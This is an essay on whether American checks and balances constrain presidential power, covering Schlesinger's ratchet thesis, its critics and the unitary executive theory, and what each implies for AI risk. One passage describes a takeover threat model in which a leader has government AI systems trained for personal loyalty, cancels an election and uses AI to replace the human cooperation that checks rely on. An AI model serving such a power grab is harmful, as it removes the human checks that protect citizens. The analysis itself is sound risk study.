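# The Imperial Presidency Thesis versus the Resilient Checks Narrative, and What Each Implies for AI Risk

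## How American presidents are checked, and why the record matters for AI

The president of the United States runs the executive branch, which has between two and three million civilian employees, and commands the armed forces. For half a century, historians, lawyers and political scientists have argued over whether the rest of the government can still hold the president to account.

The imperial presidency thesis takes its name from a 1973 book by the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. It holds that presidential power has grown for generations, especially during wars and other emergencies, and rarely shrinks back afterward. On this view, presidential power has as a result outgrown the system meant to hold it accountable.

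The resilient checks narrative holds that courts, Congress, elections, the press and government officials have repeatedly stopped or reversed serious presidential overreach. Its proponents grant that presidents overreach but put more weight on what happened afterward.

The argument now interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. They worry that a president, or someone else who controls advanced AI, could use it to gain power that nobody could take back, and they want to know how likely American institutions are to prevent that.

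### Who holds which powers

The Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes the laws, raises taxes, decides what the government may spend and can declare war. The president carries out the laws, commands the military and, with the Senate's consent, appoints judges and senior officials. The federal courts decide cases under those laws and can refuse to uphold a statute or a presidential order that conflicts with the Constitution. Congress can remove a president if the House votes to impeach by a simple majority and the Senate then votes to convict by a two-thirds majority.

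Lawyers call this arrangement the separation of powers. James Madison defended it in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that self-interest would keep it working because the people in each branch would guard their own authority against the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, quotes that line and asks whether it still describes Washington, where Congress often seems content to let the president act.

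The veto is the president's main check on Congress. A bill that has passed both houses goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by sending it back with objections. Congress can override the veto and make the bill law if two thirds of each house vote for it again. If Congress has adjourned and the president leaves the bill unsigned, the bill dies by "pocket veto", which Congress cannot override.

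Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a president needs enough support in only one of them to sustain it. With every member voting, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives are enough. From 1789 to early 2026, presidents returned 1,531 bills to Congress, and Congress overrode 112 of those vetoes, about 7 percent.

On December 29, 2025, President Trump vetoed two bills that raised no major constitutional questions. One would have lowered what Colorado communities pay for a water pipeline, and the other would have enlarged the Miccosukee Tribe's reserved area in Florida. Both had passed both houses by voice vote or unanimous consent, according to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump: Vetoed legislation*. Ten days later the House tried to override the vetoes and failed. The pipeline vote was 248 to 177, a majority of 71 but short of the 284 votes needed, according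 to the Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 9* (2026). Every Democrat who voted and 35 Republicans opposed the president. The vote on the Florida bill was 236 to 188, CBS News reported.

Katyal goes further than the civics textbook by arguing that the same arithmetic protects what a president has done alone. Suppose Congress passes a vaguely worded law. The president reads it as a grant of broad power, and the courts, which often defer to the executive in foreign affairs, accept that reading. Congress can then take the power back only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. For decades Congress avoided this problem by writing "legislative vetoes" into statutes. These clauses let it cancel an executive action without the president's signature, until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*.

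Katyal's example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay. When senior Republican senators, including John McCain, tried to regulate it in 2005, the White House threatened a veto. Even if McCain had persuaded every other senator, he would have needed two thirds of the House to override it. Congress still banned certain forms of torture that year, but in exchange it closed the federal courts to some of the detainees' claims.

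### Formal, political and internal checks

*Formal checks*, such as court rulings, statutes, budgets and impeachments, limit the president through law or constitutional procedure. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), for instance, the Supreme Court ruled that the military commissions President George W. Bush had created to try detainees were unlawful.

*Political checks* work through public opinion, elections, the press, parties and the fear of losing support. CBS News reported in *House again rebukes Trump on Iran* (2026) that four House Republicans sided with the Democrats in July 2026 to pass a resolution telling President Trump to stop fighting Iran. Whatever its legal force, such a vote shows voters that some of the president's own party object. The political scientists Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner ran five experiments inside nationally representative surveys, described in Boston University's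 *Profs Kriner & Christenson on Unilateral Action in AJPS*. They found that objections from Congress, whether to the policy or on constitutional grounds, reduced support for a president acting alone. The surveys can't show whether a president will care about that loss of support.

*Internal checks* exist because a president needs other people to do the work. Officials, lawyers and soldiers can refuse an instruction, delay it or tell the press about it. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army." The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a former junior attorney in the Justice Department, retells the story in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He also describes career officials who stall, misread their guidance or never learn what the president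 wanted.

Some of this friction is plain inefficiency, but Katyal argues that some of it is worth designing on purpose. If the State and Defense Departments both have a say over a decision, each has to persuade the other, and weak arguments are more likely to be noticed. He would add job protection for civil servants, mandatory reports to Congress and a neutral official to settle disputes between agencies. The president could still overrule all of them, but Katyal hopes the consequences of doing so would make a president hesitate.

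Scholars disagree about what constrains presidents most. In *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency*, Christenson and Kriner accept that Congress and the courts usually face steep barriers to formally stopping a president, and look to public opinion instead. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that neither law nor the institutions it creates meaningfully constrain the executive in practice, as summarized in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, this doesn't alarm them because they think politics restrains presidents just as strongly as legal limits would. Rozenshtein argues that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional", by which he means the difficulty of running the bureaucracy.

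### The scope of power and control over it

"Presidential power" can mean two easily confused things. *Scope* is what the executive branch may do, including whom it may detain, what it may regulate, and where it may send troops. *Control* is how fully the president directs the people who exercise those powers.

At Samuel Alito's Supreme Court confirmation hearing, senators asked whether his support for the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power, meant that presidents could ignore the law. Alito answered that the theory concerns who controls whatever power the executive has. He pointed to the witness table and said that the scope of that power is a separate matter of "how big is this table". Harrison (2017), in *The Unitary Executive and the Scope of Executive Power*, reviews Alito's later votes and finds that they mostly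 fit this distinction. Alito often joined opinions that rejected broad claims of presidential power, while insisting that whatever executive power existed belonged to the president.

Expanding the executive branch's scope can even reduce the president's control over it. By Katyal's figures, the branch had about 609,000 agency employees in 1930 and 2.65 million in 2004. The larger government can do far more, but it is much harder for one person to direct. If Congress creates an agency and protects its head from dismissal, the branch's scope grows without increasing the president's control over the whole. If a court then strikes down that protection, the president gains control over the agency, whose powers remain the same.

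### Sudden and gradual gains

A *seizure* is a sudden, deliberate and recognisable taking of power outside the constitution. *Accretion* is the growth of power through many small steps, most of them lawful or arguably lawful. Either can lead to the same power. In two hypothetical cases, that power is reading any citizen's private messages without a warrant.

In the seizure scenario, the president orders every phone and internet company to give the government copies of its customers' messages. Soldiers occupy the data centres. The president announces that officials will ignore any judge who objects.

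Presidential surveillance power grows over fifteen years. After a terrorist attack, Congress lets the intelligence agencies read foreigners' messages without a warrant. Three years later, government lawyers conclude in a secret memo that the law also covers Americans who write to foreigners. Some of those Americans sue, but a court dismisses the case because none of them can prove that anyone read their messages. A new president from the other party extends the programme from terrorism to drug smuggling, and a later one extends it to tax fraud. Congress passes a bill to end the programme, but the president vetoes it, and Congress falls thirty votes short of overriding the veto. By then, officials can read almost anybody's messages on the president's order.

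In a sudden seizure of power, judges, military officers and voters all face the same question on the same day. When power is concentrated slowly, different people answer different questions years apart. Several of their answers are defensible, and the process can reach its final result without anyone involved having wanted it.

Political scientists have a narrower term, *executive aggrandizement*, for gradual change that someone brings about deliberately. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines it as a process in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one by one, using legal channels such as referendums, new statutes or friendly courts so that each change can look like the will of the voters. She contrasts this with the "executive coup", a form of seizure in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution to take power all at once.

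Turkey is one of her main examples of aggrandizement. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges. More than three thousand judges lost their posts within six months.

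Brookings' *Democratic erosion* applies the term to the United States and counts interference with the independence of the civil service as part of it, so the definition covers internal checks too. In August 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the country was showing clear signs of this path under the second Trump presidency. Accretion is a wider idea that also includes powers that Congress hands over willingly and powers that build up under presidents of both parties without anyone attacking a check.

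### History as a prior

No one has seen a modern democracy face an attempt to take power with advanced AI, so anyone estimating the danger has to start from other evidence. Forecasters start with a *prior*, the probability they assign before looking at the details of a case. They usually base it on how often similar events have happened, then adjust it for those details.

The danger over some period is roughly the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. American history might help us estimate how likely institutions are to stop such an attempt. If the chance of an attempt were 10 percent, an invented figure, and institutions would stop 95 percent of attempts, the danger would be 0.5 percent. If they would stop 60 percent, it would be 4 percent, eight times as high. Two people who agree about everything AI will be able to do can still differ this much in their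 estimates of the danger because they read the history of the presidency differently.

None of the 45 people who have held the American presidency has carried out a successful executive coup. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. This gives the next president a 1 in 47 chance, or about 2 percent. The estimate is unreliable because it treats all presidents, from George Washington to Richard Nixon, as equally likely to carry out a coup, and it doesn't distinguish those who never tried from any who tried and were stopped.

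Foreign cases enlarge the sample but have a similar problem. Bermeo counts five executive coups in democracies during the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti, and only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. These counts are evidence of how often leaders suspend constitutions, but not of what share of attempts courts or soldiers defeated. Deterrence is even harder to count. The Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone* summarises Christenson's view that major unilateral actions are scarce because presidents fear the public reaction that Congress and the courts could stir up. If that is right, many of the checks' successes are actions presidents never took, which no list of episodes will include.

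When presidential power grows gradually, it isn't clear what to count. People persuaded by the resilient checks narrative tend to count episodes in which a president overreached and then lost, so they find that checks have a high success rate. The imperial presidency thesis leads people to compare the level of presidential power across decades instead. By that measure, a defeat in court may be only a small setback in a long-term increase, which implies a much lower prior probability that institutions would stop a slow, AI-assisted gain in power.

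The record also has to be adjusted for AI itself. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, was interviewed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems. Asked whether checks and balances would prevent people from using AI to seize power, she answered in part that a coup has always required many willing helpers, and that AI could do their work instead. She described a head of state who has the government's AI systems trained to be loyal to him personally and later cancels an election. She also expects slower routes to power to matter, through wealth and through the public's weakening grasp of what is going on. Rozenshtein fears that constitutional autocracy could arrive gradually, "not through a coup, but through code".

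Both describe a loss of internal checks, and every episode in the American record, including the victories in court, comes from a government that depended on human cooperation. Judges have no troops, so a ruling against a president takes effect because officials obey it.

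## Schlesinger's argument that presidential power ratchets upward

Arthur Schlesinger spent most of his career admiring strong presidents. He wrote histories praising Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy, and he worked in Kennedy's White House. When Harry Truman went to war in Korea in 1950 without asking Congress, Schlesinger defended his right to do it. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, a critic of presidential power, called Schlesinger one of the "high-flying prerogative men".

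Vietnam and Watergate changed Schlesinger's mind. By the spring of 1973 the last American combat troops had left Vietnam, but Richard Nixon was still bombing Cambodia, and investigators were tracing a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices back to people around the president. Schlesinger put aside a planned biography of Robert Kennedy to write a pamphlet on presidential power, which grew to 200,000 words in five months and appeared that November as *The Imperial Presidency*. The journalist Tom Wicker and Senator J. William Fulbright had both used the phrase a year earlier, but Schlesinger's book made it famous.

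In a passage from the book quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlesinger warned against "a conception of presidential power so spacious and peremptory" that it would transform the American system. He did not object to powerful presidents as such. In a later essay for The New Republic, he wrote that the Constitution intends a strong presidency "within an equally strong system of accountability".

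This is why he opposed most of the reforms others proposed. In *Dealing With an Out-of-Control President*, published in *The Atlantic* in the same month as the book, Schlesinger (1973) credited presidents with defending union rights, natural resources and racial justice when Congress would have done little on its own. The historian Barbara Tuchman wanted to replace the president with a committee of six. Schlesinger asked whom Congress would then impeach. Two senators wanted a single six-year term, but he thought presidents would pay less attention to voters if they could not run again.

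He even had doubts about Sam Ervin, the senator leading the Watergate investigation, whom he greatly admired. Ervin wanted congressional committees to decide when the president could withhold information from them. Schlesinger asked whether Ervin would have given that power to Joseph McCarthy, who had used his Senate committee in the 1950s to hunt for communists in the government.

Schlesinger's remedy relied more on politics than on law. He wrote that Congress could tie a president down with any number of small legal strings, but the president, like Gulliver, could always break loose. But no president, he argued, could survive losing the consent of Congress, the press and the public. He wanted Americans to treat the office with less reverence, and Congress to keep impeachment ready for the worst cases.

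### Why war drives the growth

Schlesinger's explanation starts with the president's advantage in information about foreign affairs. Members of Congress can ask farmers in their districts about a president's proposed farm programme, but when a president reports that a foreign army is about to attack, the evidence comes from the president's own spies, diplomats and generals. Schlesinger argued in The New Republic that Congress, the courts, the press and the public generally lack confidence in their own judgment about foreign affairs, so they tend to defer to the president.

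Until 1941, in Schlesinger's account, presidents lost their added power once the danger had passed. During the Civil War, Secretary of State William Seward told a London journalist that Americans elected a king every four years. Within a dozen years that idea had faded, and in 1885 a young political scientist named Woodrow Wilson described the system as "congressional government". The Spanish-American War of 1898 and the First World War strengthened the presidency again, but disillusion after 1918 led Congress to reassert itself. Franklin Roosevelt was powerful at home in the 1930s, but he couldn't stop Congress from passing strict neutrality laws while Hitler threatened Europe.

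In Schlesinger's account, presidential power has ratcheted upward mostly since 1941, whereas earlier it tended to rise and fall. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that year, the sense of danger never lifted. The Cold War followed the Second World War almost at once, and presidents kept powers that their predecessors had held only for the length of a war.

### How wartime claims came home under Nixon

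Schlesinger saw Nixon's innovation as turning powers that had grown out of foreign crises against opponents at home. Nixon usually cited national security as the justification. In 1969 and 1970 he bombed Cambodia without Congress's knowledge. In 1970 he authorised a programme of illegal domestic spying, and dropped it only when J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, objected. In 1971 he set up the "plumbers", a White House unit meant to stop leaks, whose members soon moved on to burglary, wiretapping and forgery.

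Nixon also claimed that the Constitution gave him an "executive privilege" to withhold information from Congress, and that nobody could review how he used it. In the nineteenth century, Congress had insisted that it was generally entitled to information from the executive branch, but as a courtesy had let presidents withhold some of it where that seemed reasonable. Neither side had pressed its claim to the limit.

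Earlier presidents had sometimes declined to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. Nixon used it to abolish whole programmes that Congress wanted to keep. Judges repeatedly ruled against him in 1973, but each decision covered only a particular statute. Schlesinger thought it unsatisfactory to have to sue the government every time it refused to carry out a law.

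Schlesinger wrote that if these claims had stood, the president would have answered to the voters once every four years and governed largely by decree in between. He called this a "plebiscitary presidency", and he thought Nixon was the culmination of a long development rather than an aberration. However, the war explanation fits Nixon's wiretaps, which he defended as national security, better than it fits impoundment, which he defended as thrift. A peacetime president could also have argued that Congress was wasteful.

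### Higgs's general model of the ratchet

Schlesinger, a historian, didn't turn his account into a model. The economic historian Robert Higgs built one for government as a whole in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divides each episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion in a crisis, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again from a higher level.

A ratchet requires real retrenchment after the crisis; otherwise there is only a jump. The retrenchment must also be incomplete, which for Higgs means that government stays above the level it would have reached without the crisis. That level may be higher than the one at which the crisis began. In an invented example, an index of government power stands at 100 and normally grows by 2 percent a year. Over five years, a crisis pushes the index to 200, and it then falls to 130. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110,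 so the ratchet accounts for the other 20 points. If it had fallen to 108, government would be more powerful than before, but the crisis would have added nothing. The gap also has to last, because if later growth were slow enough for the old trend to catch up, the crisis would have had only a temporary effect.

Higgs distinguishes between a government that does more of what it already did and one that gains new kinds of authority. A government can enlarge its army by hiring more soldiers, which means raising taxes to pay them. It can also draft them, and then much of the cost falls on the conscripts and never appears in the budget. Higgs thinks governments turn to commands in a crisis partly because taxpayers who saw the full cost might stop supporting the policy.

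Some of these powers outlast the crisis, usually explained by the fact that agencies and the people who benefit from them resist having the agencies shut down. Higgs accepts this explanation but gives more weight to changes in belief. People who live through rationing and price controls notice that elections still take place and churches stay open, so earlier warnings about tyranny begin to look exaggerated. Meanwhile, officials get better at running the controls, and some businesses learn to profit from them.

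One of his examples is gold. In the 1890s President Grover Cleveland kept the dollar on the gold standard even though doing so badly hurt him politically. In 1917, during the war, Congress allowed the president to regulate or prohibit dealings in gold and foreign currency, and Woodrow Wilson banned unlicensed gold exports. Exports resumed in 1919, but Congress did not repeal the law. In March 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he closed the country's banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard. Congress approved his action three days later. Higgs suspects that the experience of wartime controls had also made politicians more willing to accept the change, but he offers this as a hypothesis for historians to test.

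Many economists were unconvinced. Some treated wars and depressions as outliers in a long trend with deeper causes, and others pointed to crises that had left no lasting rise in public spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that his claim was never only about spending. He points to the lawyers and academics who served in government during the Second World War and went home with contacts, convictions and a taste for power. Many of them ran American foreign policy for decades, a legacy he says budget data would not show. He is probably right, but his reply makes the theory harder to test, since a historian who looks for changed attitudes after a crisis will usually find some.

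Higgs's model also concerns the government's power over the economy, and a crisis could strengthen Congress as much as the president. The model supports Schlesinger's argument only if the president ends up holding the new authority, as happened with gold.

### One power through every stage

The power to send troops into combat has gone through every stage of the ratchet. The crisis came in June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea. Truman sent American forces to fight without a vote in Congress, claiming he already had the authority. Congress deferred to him, funding the war without ever declaring it.

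Later presidents treated Korea as a precedent. Lyndon Johnson at least had the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, in which Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. Nixon went on fighting after Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971. The Supreme Court declined to hear challenges to the war's legality.

Presidential power then partly receded. In 1973 Congress cut off the money for bombing Cambodia and passed the War Powers Resolution, which was meant to restrain presidents from going to war on their own. Nixon's successors, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, had little room to start a war. But Ronald Reagan invaded Grenada in 1983 and bombed Libya in 1986, both without a vote in Congress. To show how far the baseline had shifted, Schlesinger cited Roosevelt's response when the French prime minister begged for help in June 1940, as France was collapsing. Roosevelt offered supplies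 but said that only Congress could make a military commitment.

The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Koenig (1981) points out in *Reassessing the "Imperial Presidency"* that over the next eighteen months Roosevelt moved American forces into Greenland and Iceland and ordered the navy to shoot at Axis ships on sight. Presidents had also started many small conflicts in the nineteenth century, so Grenada isn't much of a departure. Korea is better evidence, because a president took the country into a major war there on his own authority. Since Vietnam, presidents have been more cautious about wars of that size. Both Presidents Bush won votes in Congress before fighting Iraq, in 1991 and 2003, though neither conceded that he needed congressional approval.

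### How Schlesinger revised his argument

In the 1973 article, Schlesinger hoped that punishing Nixon's aides would deter their successors. He wrote that corruption seemed to recur in the White House about every fifty years, and he advised Americans to be on the alert around 2023.

Schlesinger later wrote that the deterrent had worn off much sooner. In The New Republic, about thirteen years after Nixon's fall, he called Congress's recovery of power after Watergate "largely make-believe". His main evidence was the Iran-Contra affair. The law required the CIA to report its secret operations to congressional committees. To avoid that, Reagan's White House moved the work to the staff of the National Security Council, a body set up to coordinate policy, and used them to sell arms to Iran and support rebels in Nicaragua.

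Schlesinger added an epilogue on Reagan to the 1989 edition. In 1998, with a special prosecutor pursuing Bill Clinton, he agreed that the imperial presidency was dormant. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he reissued the book in 2004 with a new introduction about the strain George W. Bush's war on terror was placing on the Constitution. The revisions are consistent with his theory that foreign danger drives the growth of presidential power. They also show that Schlesinger, a champion of the thesis, saw the office weaken considerably in his lifetime.

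### Why Congress gives power away

Presidents didn't have to wrest all of this from an unwilling legislature. Ervin called Congress itself "the chief aggrandizer of the Executive".

Members of Congress often find it convenient to delegate decisions. A member who votes for a broadly worded law can take credit for acting on a problem, leave the hard choices to the president, and join in the criticism if they turn out badly. Schlesinger complained of Congress's "chronic fear of responsibility" and its dependence on the executive for ideas, information and favours.

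Party loyalty makes Congress more willing to delegate power to a president who is an ally. The diplomat Averell Harriman said that constitutional arguments were largely a matter of "whose ox is getting gored". Nixon earnestly criticized presidential overreach when his party was out of power. If both parties object only to the other side's presidents, each new president can inherit the powers the last one claimed.

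Even members who want to defend Congress have trouble doing it together. A president who wins a new power gets to use all of it, while a senator who helps defend Congress's power shares the benefit with the other 534 members. The senator may also have to defy a popular president, and most members have more pressing things to do.

What happens when Congress does nothing therefore matters a great deal. In 1973 the two chambers wrote rival bills to control impoundment. Under the House version, a president's refusal to spend money would stand unless one chamber voted against it. Under Ervin's version in the Senate, the president could hold the money for up to seventy days and would then generally have to release it unless Congress voted to approve. If Congress was too divided or distracted to act, the president would win under the House bill and lose under the Senate's. War works much like the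 House bill in practice, because once troops are fighting, opponents need a majority, and perhaps enough votes to override a veto, to bring them home.

### Healy's version: the public asks for it

Gene Healy, a vice president of the Cato Institute, blames voters for much of the growth in presidential power. In *The Cult of the Presidency*, Healy (2008) recalls that in 1995 religious activists urged Senator Phil Gramm to give his presidential campaign a moral message. Gramm snapped that he wasn't running for preacher. He finished fifth in the Iowa caucuses, and according to Healy few serious candidates have repeated his mistake.

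In Healy's book of the same name, scholars and columnists encourage the public to expect too much of presidents. Scholars celebrate presidents who break free of constitutional limits, and columnists call on them to dream great dreams. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Return of the Imperial Presidency?* recounts that moments after Bush addressed Congress in September 2001, the historian Michael Beschloss announced on television, with evident enthusiasm, that the imperial presidency was back. If voters expect the president to solve every problem, a president who respects the limits of the office will disappoint them, and a rival who promises more will have the advantage.

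Schlesinger (1987), in *The Constitution and Presidential Leadership*, cites a poll of 1,004 Americans that year in which 49 percent thought the president could suspend the Constitution in a national emergency. But nearly half also thought the Constitution contained Karl Marx's "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need", so the answers may reflect poor knowledge of the Constitution more than any longing for a strong leader.

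The end of the Cold War was a rough test of the two explanations. If foreign danger drives the growth of presidential power, that power should have shrunk in the 1990s, whereas peace should have made less difference if public expectations drive it. The Cato Institute's study of Clinton's foreign policy acknowledges that in January 1993 there was some reason to hope presidential power would shrink. The result was mixed. Schlesinger found the imperial presidency dormant in 1998, but the next year Clinton bombed Serbia for eleven weeks without authorisation from Congress.

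Healy also wants to shrink the president's role, whereas Schlesinger wanted the public to watch a strong president closely. In 2024 the Cato Institute promoted an updated edition of Healy's book, in which he argued that partisan hatred had made this task more urgent. The more voters fear the other party, the more they have to lose if its candidate takes over a powerful office.

### The case that the presidency is weak

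Many presidents have found the office frustrating. Koenig, a political scientist, quotes John Adams complaining that the president "has not influence enough" and Herbert Hoover calling the job "a compound hell". An essay in The Wilson Quarterly (1977) portrayed the president as "a hapless giant" constrained by rivals. Such complaints are weak evidence about how much power presidents have, because they also depend on how much presidents want to do. A president trying to end a depression, for example, can hold enormous power and still feel helpless.

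Koenig's evidence about Congress is more substantial. In 1934, when Roosevelt was at the height of his popularity, the Senate rejected his treaty on the St. Lawrence Seaway and refused him the power to embargo arms, and Congress overrode his veto of a bill that raised veterans' pensions. Congress pushed reluctant presidents into war in 1812 and 1898. It rejected Nixon's modest legislative proposals more often than those of any other modern president. These cases are evidence against the view that Congress has always been passive, but much of the list comes from before Pearl Harbor, when Schlesinger also thought Congress could resist presidents.

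Koenig argues that presidential power moves in cycles, rising in wars and depressions and falling when the public tires of them. He presents this as an alternative to steady growth, the view he attributes to Schlesinger. But Schlesinger's ratchet also allows for declines. To refute it, Koenig would have to show that power falls back to the level it would have reached without the crisis, and a list of weak presidents who followed strong ones doesn't show that. He was also writing in 1981, before Reagan had shown how quickly the office could recover.

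Koenig's point about Vietnam is stronger. Congress paid for the war every year and could have ended it by refusing, so he calls it a congressional war as well as a presidential one. This fits an account in which Congress let presidents have the war power better than one in which they simply stole it. But Koenig passes over the fact that Congress can't cut off funds for a war it doesn't know about. He credits Congress with ending the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off funds, but that happened in 1973, four years after the bombing began in secret.

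The political scientist Richard Neustadt made the classic case that presidential power is limited in *Presidential Power* (1960). He argued that presidents can command very little and get most of what they want by persuading other people that cooperating is in their own interest. A president has favours to trade, but so do senators, governors and agency heads. This account describes the passage of a budget well, but is less useful for a decision to bomb another country, which a president can often carry out by giving an order.

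Neustadt returned to the subject in January 2001 and found the office weaker still. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Diminished Presidency* summarises his reasons. After Watergate, Congress repealed most of the discretionary powers that presidents had gained by declaring an emergency, many of which dated from Wilson's time. Presidents could no longer reorganise departments without Congress's approval or impound money, and a single senator could secretly block their appointments. He made a strong case that domestic powers can shrink, which any simple version of the ratchet argument has to account for.

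But Neustadt acknowledged that the most important formal powers, including command of the armed forces, were intact. He also thought that war, or the threat of it, no longer kept Congress from attacking the president. The September 11 attacks tested that view within the year. Three days later, both chambers voted to let Bush use force against those responsible, with only one member opposed.

Gerald Ford, who served in Congress for more than two decades before becoming president, criticised both institutions. In *Two Ex-Presidents Assess the Job*, a pair of essays by Ford and Nixon that *Time* published in 1980, he wrote that the country had "not an imperial presidency but an imperiled presidency". Party leaders in Congress could no longer deliver their members' votes, so a president had nobody to make a deal with. This made it harder for presidents to pass laws, but also harder for Congress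 to organise against a president who acted without legislation. In 1983, with Reagan in office, Ford told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Gerald Ford on Reagan, Watergate, and state of the presidency*, that recent years had seen both an imperial presidency and an imperiled one.

He also complained about the bureaucracy, writing in Time that a president could give an order to a cabinet secretary and find it "totally mutilated" by the time it reached the field. He said officials had ignored presidents of both parties for years, and he wished he could have had a few fired. This is a serious objection to the idea that presidents control everything done in their name, but it doesn't show that the executive branch has little power. An official who ignores the president may still be regulating a factory or approving a wiretap. Schlesinger had noticed the same resistance and thought it had helped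 create the imperial presidency, because presidents who couldn't get the departments to do what they wanted had built up a White House staff that would.

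## The unitary executive theory and its critics

Lawyers in Reagan's Justice Department thought presidents should not have to work around the departments. They responded with the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power, so Congress may not protect agency heads from dismissal. Few judges accepted it at the time, but on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices endorsed its central claim. They ruled that President Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission because her views didn't match his priorities.

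### The argument for a single head

Article II of the Constitution opens by vesting "the executive Power" in "a President". Supporters of the theory read this as giving all of the executive power to one person, so an official who enforces a law is using power that belongs to the president. The president must also "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", which nobody could do alone. Supporters conclude that the president must be able to dismiss the people who do the work, because otherwise the president would have to answer for officials who could ignore instructions.

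The law professors Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo set out the theory's history in *The Unitary Executive* (2008). They divide presidential control into three powers: to fire officials who make policy, to tell them how to use their discretion, and to cancel their decisions. Most of the court cases concern the first, because an official who fears dismissal will usually accept the other two.

The democratic argument comes from Alexander Hamilton, who warned in the *Federalist Papers* that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and the public can't tell whom to punish. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on this argument in his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Voters can't dismiss a trade commissioner, but they can vote out a president who keeps a bad one. Roberts also quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the dissenters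 in the case, who wrote that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it.

Elections are a blunt way to supervise an agency, though. A voter who likes the president's tax policy but dislikes the commission's handling of mergers has only one vote to express both views, and a second-term president cannot run again.

Most of Calabresi and Yoo's book is a history of all 43 presidencies from George Washington to George W. Bush. Long practice can settle an unclear point in the Constitution only if both Congress and the president accept it, and Calabresi and Yoo argue that presidents never accepted limits on their control of the executive branch. Franklin Roosevelt fits their account well. In 1937 a committee he appointed complained that independent agencies had become a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

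In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. More than a dozen presidents signed laws that protected agency heads from dismissal, and none vetoed one. A century without a veto is hard to reconcile with constant resistance, even though a signature is weak evidence that a president agreed with every clause, since presidents can't veto part of a bill.

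Like Alito, other believers in the theory have rejected broad claims of presidential power. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the government could not hold an American citizen as an enemy combatant without criminal charges unless Congress suspended the right to challenge detention in court. Calabresi and Yoo distinguish their theory from George W. Bush's broad claims of inherent wartime power. Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch voted against Trump's tariffs four months before siding with him in *Slaughter*.

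### What Congress decided in 1789

The Constitution provides for removing officials by impeachment but doesn't mention dismissal. In 1789, when the First Congress created the Department of Foreign Affairs, it debated who could dismiss officials. Some members of the House thought the Senate, which had to approve appointments, also had to approve dismissals. Hamilton had taken that position in *Federalist* No. 77. Other members thought Congress could assign the power however it liked. James Madison led a third group, who believed the power to remove officials was part of the executive power and so already belonged to the president.

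The draft bill described the department's head as "removable by the President". Madison's allies persuaded the House to delete those words, which might have suggested that Congress was granting the removal power. They substituted a clause about who would keep the department's records "whenever the said principal officer shall be removed from office by the President". Congress then did the same for the War and Treasury departments.

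Roberts infers that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon. Sotomayor replies that the House was only deciding whether the Senate had a say in removals. No version of the bill would have limited the president's reasons for firing someone, so the House never voted on that question. Roberts can point to Madison's speeches, but Sotomayor's reading fits the votes better. She also cites the law professor Saikrishna Prakash, who concluded in 2006 that the First Congress had not denied later Congresses the authority to modify the president's removal power. Prakash is broadly sympathetic to presidential control, and Roberts cites his later work.

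British practice also counts against the majority's view. Parliament often restricted the Crown's ability to dismiss even high officers, so it isn't obvious that Americans in 1787 would have understood "executive power" to include an unlimited right to fire officers.

### From a postmaster to the consumer bureau

The first major case was *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required, and Myers sued for back pay. The Court ruled against him, holding that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's approval to remove an executive officer. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote far more broadly than the case required, defending a general presidential power to dismiss subordinates.

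Roosevelt relied on that opinion in 1933 when he fired William Humphrey, a conservative on the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had created the commission in 1914 to police unfair business methods. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the law let presidents remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his lost pay.

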